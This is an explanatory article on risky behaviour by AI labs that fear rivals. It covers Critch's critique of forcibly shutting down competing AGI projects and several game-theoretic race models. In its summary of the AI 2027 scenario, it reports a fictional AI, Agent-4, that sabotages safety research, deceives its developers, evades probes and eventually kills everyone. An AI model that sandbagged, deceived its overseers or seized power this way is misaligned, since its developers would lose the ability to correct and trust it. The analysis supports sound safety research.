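# Risky behaviour under pressure in a lab that controls a powerful technology and fears being stopped by competitors

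## What is the danger, and who described it?

A team that develops a powerful technology before anyone else may not keep its advantage. Rivals can copy the work, build defences against it, or ask a court or government to stop the team. A team that expects this has a reason to use the technology early, and the reason gets stronger as the expected loss gets closer. The danger is that people who think they have little time will check less, and with some technologies a single unchecked act could do irreversible damage.

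Recent discussion of the problem centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The companies most likely to face the problem are frontier labs, which develop some of the most capable AI systems. Much of the worry about AGI concerns misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. A powerful enough misaligned system could raise existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

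A team's lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, in time or in capability. Its window is the period in which it believes it can act before rivals can stop it, defend themselves or catch up. An outsider could in principle measure the lead, but the window depends on the team's guess about what others will do, so a team with a comfortable lead can still believe, rightly or wrongly, that it has only weeks to act.

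### Critch's prediction

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described the danger in an online post in April 2022. He was arguing against a plan he kept hearing from people around effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) and the overlapping rationalist community. Under the plan, the first team to build an AGI that safely follows instructions uses it to force every other AGI project in the world to close. People who discuss the plan call this step a pivotal act. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the phrase, used it more broadly for roughly any act that greatly improves humanity's long-run prospects, but here it means only the forced shutdown.

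Critch used "forcibly" to refer to methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples were hacking into competitors' systems to destroy their data, sending out tiny robots that wreck AI hardware without hurting anyone, flooding the media with machine-written campaigns until competitors are legally forced to close, and making threats. The plan appeals to people who think the alternative is extinction partly because none of these methods requires killing anyone.

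The case for the plan rests on two premises. The first is that AGI could kill everyone unless its makers align it with great care. The second is that if the first safe team lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build unsafe AGI. Critch accepted both, except that he would say the world, rather than the team, lets the other projects continue, but he denied that the plan follows from them. He argued that a lab on its way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who did not believe in them, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He objected to AGI labs planning to build a means of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, but not to humanity having one.

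Critch also predicted that simply having the plan would harm a team's external and internal relations, perhaps for years before any AGI exists. Staff who saw the rest of the world as an adversary would not trust neighbouring institutions, and those institutions would not want to work with them. An "us against the world" attitude would also be hard to keep up in a growing organisation, as people left for other institutions, new hires voiced the wrong opinions, and colleagues began to suspect one another of defecting from the plan.

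His remaining prediction, risky behaviour, concerns the day the team does wield a powerful technology. Its members will feel pressure to "finally make a difference" with it, and to do so before competitors can shut them down or at least defend themselves. This, he wrote, will make it hard to stop the team from doing rash things that increase existential risk. (Elsewhere in the post he argued that the plan also makes other labs race and fear for their safety.)

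Critch explicitly presented all this as a prediction, and he cited no data, historical cases or studies of organisations to support it. He reported that he had heard the argument for the plan from dozens of people, and that at least a dozen of its advocates were not joking. He added that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to have this plan.

The prediction can also apply to a lab that never meant to attack anybody, because the pressure Critch described needs only a powerful technology and a belief that rivals will soon respond. A plan to attack would probably make matters worse. It selects for recruits who can tolerate a hostile stance towards outsiders, and a team on bad terms with outsiders has fewer people to ask for a second opinion.

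### Five claims in one

Critch's two-sentence prediction of risky behaviour contains at least five claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

1. The team feels pressure to use what it has. Letters, minutes and the testimony of staff could show this.
2. The team believes that delay will let rivals stop it or defend themselves. The belief may well be correct. Critch does not mention rivals who simply catch up, but a team that expects them to has much the same reason to hurry.
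3. It therefore acts with less checking than it would otherwise have done. Speed alone does not establish this, because a team can work longer hours and run every test. The signs to look for are shortened tests, skipped reviews, and safeguards that the team waives because of what a rival is doing.
4. Colleagues who object cannot restrain it.
5. Existential risk ends up higher than if the team had waited.

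The claim about existential risk is by far the hardest to test, because it depends on what would have happened if the team had held back, and a rival might then have done something worse. Whether a decision was rash depends on how the team reached it, not on how it turned out.

A chain of five claims is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose, for illustration, that each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is then about 33% (0.8⁵). That is still alarming when the outcome is a higher risk of extinction, and it leaves out shorter routes to that outcome. For example, if nobody on the team objects, it makes no difference whether objectors could have restrained the team.

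The team in Critch's prediction already has the technology and is hurrying to use it. This differs from a lab that trails its rivals and may cut corners to catch up, by training a system too quickly or releasing it before the tests are done. The difference affects what a safeguard can do, because a team with a three-month lead could use that time for testing if it were willing to see the lead shrink, while a team that is behind has no lead to give up. Both can still make the same mistake, and a single lab may move from one position to the other in a few months.

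### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder dominate the world. The holder may not use it, and Bostrom gives reasons why human organisations might hold back. *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's summary of the relevant chapter, illustrates these reasons with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

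One reason is aversion to risk. Suppose a state holds territory worth *w*, and an attack offers even odds of ending up with 2*w* or with nothing. The average result is *w*, which the state already has. But most governments value the territory they hold far more than they would value gaining the same amount again, so they decline. (In symbols, ½u(2w) + ½u(0) is less than u(w) whenever the value u rises more and more slowly as holdings grow.) Another reason is the fear of splits. If a coalition with 60% support sets out to overrule the other 40%, one of its own factions might turn against it halfway. The act itself also costs money, kills people, and may lose the public's support.

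Some of these restraints look weaker for a lab with AGI. Dialogue Review describes a state that could disarm every other country at the flick of a switch, with no deaths or damage, which would remove most of the objection that acting brings heavy losses. Risk aversion restrains a team only while it thinks waiting is safe, and a team convinced that the next lab's AGI will kill everyone would see both acting and waiting as gambles. The fear of splits within the team is weakened less. This fits a little awkwardly with Critch's post, which treats distrust inside the team purely as a harm, because if Bostrom is right, that distrust might sometimes stop the team from acting at all.

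A lab is also much smaller than a state. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online discussion of the chapter, a participant offered the American nuclear monopoly as an example of a near-decisive advantage. Grace replied that the monopoly might have let the country dominate the world, but that any small group involved would have found this hard. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, added that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing other people's. If so, a leading lab has reason to fear being stopped, though a government may be more able to stop it than a competitor.

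Writers have also disagreed about how likely such an advantage is. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, on the AI Impacts site, that even if AI transforms the world fairly gradually, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project will be able to gain one. He added that a human project with a well-aligned AI might choose not to take over. He later attached a note saying his original argument "made a big mistake", so the 30% should carry little weight. His distinction between being able to take over and choosing to do so does not depend on that number.

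Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists a deliberate version of this danger, in which one state, elite group or individual gains a decisive technological advantage and uses it to harm everybody else. The team Critch describes is trying to save everybody else, so it is harder to recognise as a threat, from outside and probably from inside as well.

### The decision in *AI 2027*

The most detailed picture of such a team under pressure is *AI 2027* (2025), a work of fiction written as a forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of the company's research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed and making a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind.

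Then OpenBrain's staff find signs that Agent-4 is misaligned. Copies of it do better on some safety research tasks when researchers add random noise to them, as though they had been using part of their ability for sabotage. Probes that read the system's internal activity keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover that the work gives no reason for, though the probes are prone to false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its weaker predecessor until the team understands what is happening. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause might give China the lead.

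Two months look precious to them because each week now brings what used to be a year of progress, so a complete two-month stop would forgo almost nine years of progress at the old pace. An employee leaks the safety team's memo, the government sets up a joint committee with the company, and the two sides repeat their argument before it. Those who want to continue point out that the alternatives to losing the lead are sabotaging the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or reaching a last-minute treaty, and that both seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive proposes a compromise of some extra safety training, better monitoring, and almost full speed.

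In one ending of the story, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, the company applies some quick fixes that make the warning signs go away, and a successor to Agent-4 eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company brings in outside researchers and confirms that Agent-4 had been deceiving it. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the pause. Even this hopeful ending includes a forced shutdown of rivals, as the President then uses existing emergency economic powers to close the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and pass most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Meanwhile, DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned too, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it cuts corners with a quick remedy that seems fine to everyone present.

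OpenBrain's choice only partly matches Critch's prediction. The company is under pressure and believes its chance to act is running out, and in the ending where the committee carries on, it also does too little checking. But it does not attack DeepCent. It acts rashly by continuing to rely on a system that its own staff suspect, and it fears being overtaken more than being shut down. No one silences the objectors, who write memos and brief the committee but lose a vote.

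None of this is evidence that a real lab would behave the same way, because the writers chose the dilemma and both outcomes. They did try to be accurate, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the ending in which the company races on, because it seemed most plausible to them. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, though their median estimates were somewhat later. A follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

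The group has since proposed a plan that it prefers to either ending, Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, make the labs more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

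## When is it reasonable to act before rivals can respond?

One reader who commented on Critch's post agreed that it would be very dangerous for a team to rush into a pivotal act without being sure that its own AI was aligned. But the reader thought that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning could handle the problem: the team should compare the risk that its AI is misaligned if it acts now with the risk that somebody else creates a misaligned AI while it waits. The reader asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased when they make this comparison.

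The reply is fair but incomplete. Acting early can be rational, and a team that keeps testing while a careless rival overtakes it has also made a mistake. Writing out the calculation shows where a bias would do the most damage, though it does not settle whether teams are biased.

### The waiting calculation

Suppose a team could use its AI today or test it for another month first. Let *q*₀ be the chance that acting today ends in catastrophe, and *q*₁ the lower chance that acting after a month of testing does. Let *h* be the chance that rivals stop the team during that month. Let *a* be the chance that humanity survives if the act goes right, and *b* the chance that it survives if rivals stop the team.

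Acting today gives humanity a survival chance of (1 − *q*₀)*a*. Waiting gives *hb* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*₁)*a*, because either rivals stop the team or it goes ahead with a better-tested system. Rearranging shows that waiting is better when

*a*(*q*₀ − *q*₁) > *h*[(1 − *q*₁)*a* − *b*]

The left-hand side is the benefit of the month of testing, and the right-hand side is the chance of losing the opportunity multiplied by how bad losing it would be.

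As an invented example, suppose *a* is 95% and a month of testing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%.

| Chance that rivals stop the team (*h*) | Chance of survival if they do (*b*) | Survival if the team acts now | Survival if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 76.0% | 79.7% |
| 30% | 70% | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 76.0% | 74.7% |
| 30% | 20% | 76.0% | 62.5% |

The AI and the tests are the same in every row, but the team should wait in the top two rows and act in the bottom two because its beliefs about rivals differ. Its belief about what follows if rivals stop it matters most. If *b* is 70%, the team should wait unless it thinks the chance that rivals will stop it within the month is above about 44%. If *b* is 20%, a chance of 8% is enough to justify acting.

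So a biased team could make the wrong decision even if it judges its own technology correctly. Testing gives the team some evidence about *q*₀ and *q*₁, but it can't test *b*, which depends on how the world would fare if someone else were in charge. People who joined a lab because they distrusted the other labs will probably estimate *b* to be low.

The same reader also argued that a team that finds it could destroy every competing project should conclude that AI is advancing fast, that others are close behind, and that regulation is too weak, since it failed to stop the team itself. On this argument, merely having the option raises *h* and lowers *b*, which favours acting. A second reader was not convinced, because an AI might be able to disable its competitors after spending a month finding a few bugs in widely used software, which would not show that AI was advancing especially fast. This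 objection seems right, and it means that the power to sabotage a rival is weak evidence about how soon the rival will have the same power.

The 95% estimate for *a* is also generous. Another reader asked what the team was supposed to do after destroying everyone's chips, since governments would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild the factories. If *a* were 70%, even the better-tested act would give humanity a 59.5% chance. A team that put *b* at 70% would then do better to let its rivals stop it.

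The inequality covers a single month, so a team would have to apply it again at the end of each one. Suppose the team is in the top row, and the second, third and fourth months of testing would bring the risk down from 15% to 12%, then 10%, then 9%. It should test for three months and then act, because the fourth month would reduce the risk too little to be worth another 10% chance of losing the opportunity.

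Testing can also help when it doesn't fix anything. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is misaligned, and a month of tests would reveal the fault in half of those cases without fixing it. A team that drops the plan whenever it finds the fault avoids half of the catastrophes. If humanity then has a 70% chance of surviving, the overall chance of survival rises from 76% to 83%, ignoring the chance that rivals intervene. Testing is close to pointless for a team that will act whatever the results, because it gets none of this benefit.

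### Disclosure, handover and consent

Instead of acting or waiting, the team could tell a government or another outside body what it has built, or hand the system over. The chance of survival after that is *d*. In the bottom row of the table, where acting easily beats waiting, disclosure would still be the best choice if *d* were above 76%. A team that puts *b* at 20% could still be fairly hopeful about *d*, because it would have prepared the handover and had some say in who received the system, whereas *b* applies when a rival or a court has stopped the team against its will.

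In a follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argues that humanity as a whole should still make a large change of course. He says that involving more actors takes more coordination, but may be more practicable than a single act and may involve less extreme risk-taking. Critics of his earlier post doubted that outsiders would do anything useful. One noted that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though scientists had demonstrated frightening results and campaigners had plenty of regulatory ideas. The danger is also easier to understand than the danger from AI, and far less money is at stake. This critic also thought that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely.

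That argument for a low *d* has some merit. Others in the discussion answered that regulating AI might be hard but still better than acting unilaterally, if unilateral attempts go badly enough. Nobody gave comparable estimates of the two chances. Disclosure could also alert rivals to what is possible, leaving the team less time to act. But a team that has not estimated *d* has not done the cost-benefit calculation that the reader recommended.

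Even if the team's calculation is correct, one can object that it is gambling with other people's lives. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues this in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He imagines a taxi driver who comes to an opening drawbridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's then-upcoming decision on whether to release its GPT-5 model. He thinks three differences make the AI case worse: nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability, the stakes are vastly greater, and the people at risk have not been asked, as the taxi passengers were.

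The analogy leaves out the pressure that worried Critch. Passengers who refuse to jump the bridge are safe, but a team that fears a careless rival thinks waiting is dangerous too. A closer analogy would add a lorry with failing brakes coming up behind. Jumping might then be sensible, but the driver could still ask the passengers first, and one of them might notice that the lorry is further away than he thinks.

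Häggström accepts that the medical standard of informed consent does not carry over to projects that put eight billion people at risk. Giving everybody a veto would stop every large project, but without a veto some people would bear a risk they had not agreed to. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. No lab could arrange that in a month, but a team that discloses its plans can at least begin to seek consent, while a team that must surprise its rivals cannot. The objection about consent is therefore also a reason to prefer disclosure.

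The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and has put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because the risks add up. If each release carried a 2% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would pass 50% at the 35th release. He thinks developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. In the waiting calculation, the team would then have to persuade somebody outside it that its value for *q*₀ is right.

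He is impatient with the argument that if one company does not build the technology, another will. He says it may explain what companies do but does not automatically excuse it. The argument also includes the factual claim that one team's restraint would not change what the others do, which is worth checking.

### How a lead pays for safety

How much rivals hurry depends on how much they expect the team to hurry, so *h* depends on those expectations too. The waiting calculation leaves this out because it assumes *h* is fixed.

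*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of a race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

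Suppose everybody knows everybody's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, which is its chance of a safe success. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete if *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chooses a higher level than that, the runner-up will undercut it.

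The model measures the lead on the same scale as safety, so a lead of 1 would let the leader take complete precautions even against the most hostile rival. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Increasing the lead to 0.3 raises the safety level to 0.6. Keeping the lead at 0.1 and cutting enmity to about 0.17 has the same effect, and at an enmity of 0.1 the leader can be completely safe.

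The reader who recommended cost-benefit reasoning also argued that good people should be equally happy for any other good person to build the first AGI, so they have no need to race one another. In the model, this is zero enmity, and the racing stops. The history of the leading labs is discouraging, though. Häggström recounts that OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and later xAI arose from distrust of OpenAI.

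More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Take two teams with enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and 67% if both know everything. At an enmity of 0.5, the figures are zero and 42%. With five teams, full information and enmity of 1, the chance is 83%. Teams that know nothing all choose the same moderate level of care, but a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More transparency between labs could therefore raise the risk in a close race, if they learn how near they are to each other and nothing else changes.

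The model is crude because teams cannot attack each other or make agreements. It measures a team's enmity by where a rival's safe success falls on a scale from disaster to the team's own safe success. A team that regards the disaster as extinction should rate a rival's safe success nearly as high as its own, so its enmity should be tiny and a small lead should be enough for full safety. Teams in this model behave recklessly only if they see a rival's safe victory as not far from catastrophe. People who describe a rival country's AGI as the end of freedom may believe that, but it is an odd view for one safety-minded lab to take of another.

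### When the size of the catastrophe stops mattering

If Armstrong and colleagues are right, making the disaster worse relative to everything else should make everybody more careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to the opposite conclusion. David Tan, a finance researcher, considers two players who must each decide when to deploy AGI. The one who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned and produces value *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π it is misaligned and each player loses *D*. The expected payoffs are

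Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Each player prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is larger than the follower's. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both payoffs and cancels, so a player should deploy once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], which Tan calls the pre-emption threshold. A player with no rival would instead compare deploying with doing nothing, and deploying is better only if *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Unlike the pre-emption threshold, this break-even value rises with *D*.

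Take a cost of 1, no share for the follower, and an even chance of alignment. The pre-emption threshold is 2. The break-even value is 12 if the catastrophe costs 10, and 102 if it costs 100. Now suppose that AGI is worth 10. With the smaller catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower expects to lose 5. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, and each would still rather lead than follow. With the larger catastrophe they expect to lose 46 and 50, and the advantage of leading is still exactly 4. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse. (One proposition in his draft subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

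Tan then drops the assumption that both players are equally safe. If a player thinks its own AGI is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by *D*(π_self − π_rival), which he calls the "saviour premium". Suppose the player puts its own chance at 50% and its rival's at 40%. With *D* at 10, the premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deploying, so the player should go ahead even if AGI has no value. With *D* at 100, the premium is 10. So if a team trusts itself even slightly more than its rival, a greater fear of catastrophe makes it hurry more. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though they cannot both be right. Tan links this to the unilateralist's curse, in which the actor who most overrates an act is the one likely to carry it out.

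The cancellation depends on the assumption in Tan's model that the follower faces exactly the same chance of catastrophe as the leader, so holding back does nothing to reduce it. This assumption is reasonable when both players are ready to deploy immediately, but much less so when one lab has a real lead.

Tan's own formula for alignment shows why. He assumes that the chance of alignment grows with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose that a year of research has brought it to 50%, and that the rival needs three more months before it can deploy anything. If the leader holds back and the rival deploys after 15 months of equally good research, the formula gives a 58% chance of alignment, so the risk of catastrophe falls from 50% to 42%. The two terms no longer cancel. The pre-emption threshold becomes about 3.6 when the loss from catastrophe is 10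 and about 18 when it is 100. Those are still well below the break-even values of 12 and 102, so the pressure to hurry remains, but a worse catastrophe now makes the leader more cautious. Even this understates the case for waiting, because the leader could spend most of the three months on research and still deploy first.

Tan partly accepts this point when he discusses monitoring. He says that if a leader can verify that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, it can ignore the threat and go back to asking whether deployment is worth the risk. The danger returns near the end of the race, when a lagging player sees that its rival is almost ready and may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. So a lab should establish whether a rival could deploy before the lab finishes its next round of tests, rather than rely on a general sense that a race is on.

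### Tan's remedies

One of Tan's proposals is to share the prize through a "windfall clause", a commitment to redistribute very large profits from AI. A bigger share for the follower narrows the difference between leading and following, while the leader still pays the whole cost of deploying. In the example, the pre-emption threshold rises from 2 to 4 if the follower gets a quarter of the value, and to 10 if it gets 40%. At an even split, nobody gains by going first, so the threshold becomes infinite.

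Closing the suicide region completely would require promising the follower about 45% of the value when the loss from catastrophe is 10, and 49.5% when it is 100. Tan is not very worried about setting the share too high, because he thinks the world can recover from a delay but not from ruin. A bigger difficulty is that the follower has to believe the promise before anyone has AGI to share. Power is also harder to divide than money. A team that wants AGI in order to shut down all other projects cannot offer those projects half of that power.

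Tan's other main proposal is to make the leader alone liable for some extra loss. The follower does not bear this loss, so it does not cancel out. In his formula, the leader waits for the socially best moment if the liability is at least 2*D*, because a planner looking after both players would count the catastrophe once for each. He admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral, but a smaller sum would still help. In the example, a liability of 2 doubles the pre-emption threshold to 4.

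The threat of a lawsuit can't deter a lab from risking human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Tan therefore wants labs to put up money beforehand, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and to forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In his formula, however, a lab loses the money only if its AGI turns out to be misaligned, whereas under this rule a lab that deployed without certification would lose it for certain. If the odds of misalignment are even, the rule would need only half as much collateral to have the same effect. Neither version does much to deter a lab that expects its rival to gain everything, since it may consider winning worth the forfeited money. Tan acknowledges this, which is why he wants to combine liability with sharing.

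He also doubts that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI accident, would slow the race. It might persuade both players that *D* is larger than they had thought, but *D* does not affect the pre-emption threshold. If each side believes it is the safer one, a larger *D* increases the saviour premium and makes both move faster. The accident would help only if it led regulators to change the payoffs. This conclusion from the model depends on *D* cancelling out of the threshold. If holding back buys time for safety research, players who learn that *D* is larger have a reason to hold back for longer.

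### Models in which restraint can last

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong forum essay, summarises the popular case for racing as the belief that if we do not build AGI, somebody else will, and that would be worse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to build superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which a state does better by cooperating if it can count on the other to do the same. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also imply that racing is extremely dangerous, because it risks war between great powers and loss of control over the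 AI, and could undermine liberal democracy.

Either description can be correct, and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) works out the conditions for each. In its model, developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach it receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk.

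If a country accelerates while its rival stays on the baseline path, it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c* from the added risk. Mutual restraint is therefore stable when *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Suppose that being first is worth 10 (*A*), being second is worth 2 (*B*), and *x* is 25%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 2. If *c* is 1, each country will accelerate whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 3, each expects 6 from mutual restraint and only 5 from accelerating alone, so neither has a reason to move first.

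Mutual racing is stable too, even when *c* is 3. A country facing a rival that has already accelerated expects 1 if it holds back and 3 if it joins in. Both countries bear the cost *c* either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, just as *D* doesn't in Tan's model. Tan therefore disagrees with Abraham and colleagues less than it seems. They agree that the size of the catastrophe no longer matters to a player that is certain its rival will race. The RAND model also includes the earlier situation, in which the rival has not yet chosen and a country can keep the catastrophe from becoming a risk by holding back. Tan replies that the race has already begun, so acceleration is the default, but this is an empirical claim that a lab could get wrong.

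The RAND researchers also model a game with many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. Countries benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime, and a country that breaks an agreement can expect its rival to race from then on. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, both countries show restraint as long as they gain more from careful development than from racing in the period before AGI. As the chance of AGI in the next round rises, those interim gains matter less and the advantage of getting AGI first matters more. A country that gets AGI immediately by breaking the agreement also escapes punishment, because the game ends. So an agreement that has worked for years could fail in the last few months before AGI, when a lab is most likely to feel that it is running out of time to act. The threat of punishment also depends on each country being able to see what the other is doing, which is why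 Abraham and colleagues stress verification so heavily.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would each choose a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk but is more likely to lose. Because a pausing state can still win, their "pause" is closer to slow and very careful development than to a complete stop. They measure how bad a catastrophe would be, *C*, against the value of a safe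 win, which they set at 1.

In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, where capability counts for much more than luck, Roussel and colleagues' formulas imply that both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Those who expect extinction would put *C* far above 8.9. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about who will win also lowers them, because a sprint is then less likely to succeed. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always achieves it, so the uncertainty is about the result of the race.

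The paper argues that governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful, and cites open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and the new national AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence of how states weigh catastrophe against supremacy, because a government can set up a safety institute and still want to win. The paper also accepts that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

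Its results for uneven races are more relevant to a lab that is ahead. In one case, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states did the same thing. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner does best to pause, while the laggard does best to race and try to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". Pausing sharply lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning, to 62%. But only the laggard's victory now carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the overall risk drops from 15% to about 6%. If the states were evenly matched, a pause by one of them alone would lower it only to about 12%. In this model, then, holding back lowers the risk even against a rival that refuses to slow down, and lowers it most when the player holding back has the largest lead.

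## How do rivals react to a lab that may act against them?

A lab that plans to disable its rivals has to keep the plan secret or face their response. Critch thought secrecy would fail and rivals would respond long before the lab had anything to attack them with. He described two "intention consequences", which follow from having the plan even if the lab never carries it out.

If one lab means to shut down every other project, its rivals have a reason to race, because they can survive only by beating it. A lab that loses also gives up its say over the future and the chance to try its own ideas about making AI safe. Critch expected this to make all the labs more desperate and less careful. Rivals also become afraid when people who leave the lab reveal the plan, which shows that the lab is willing to violate their property. They may fear for their own safety as well as their computers, because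 a raid on a data centre could go wrong and hurt somebody.

Critch's follow-up post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, added that frightened rivals might try to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. The plan should also worry the lab's own chief executive, because staff who are willing to invade other companies for the greater good might one day steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

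### How fear shortens the window

Suppose an engineer moves to a rival lab and mentions that her old colleagues talk about disabling competitors. Her new managers can't tell how serious the talk is, so they bring their own launch forward and ask the government to look into the first lab. The first lab notices both moves and concludes it has less time than it thought.

In the waiting calculation, a small rise in the chance of being stopped can change the decision. In the example where humanity has a 20% chance of survival if rivals stop the team, the team should test for another month as long as the chance that rivals stop it in that month is below about 8%. A team that starts at 5% should therefore wait, but if its rivals' alarm raises the chance to 10%, it should act at once, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether the AI is safe.

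Critch offered no example of this happening, and it might not happen if, for instance, the rival doesn't believe the story or is already working as fast as it can. But it could happen even if the first lab has no plan. Critch wrote his original post partly because people kept joking to him that some lab should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. When he pressed them, they said they didn't mean it, but he worried that such jokes would frighten outsiders as the technology became real.

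Something similar may be happening between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is racing has been created and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

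### Who should hold the off switch?

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware quickly in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building one recklessly. He called this Idea A, for "alright", and gave the example of a non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics. Idea B, for "bad", was that the teams developing AGI should be the ones planning to build these weapons.

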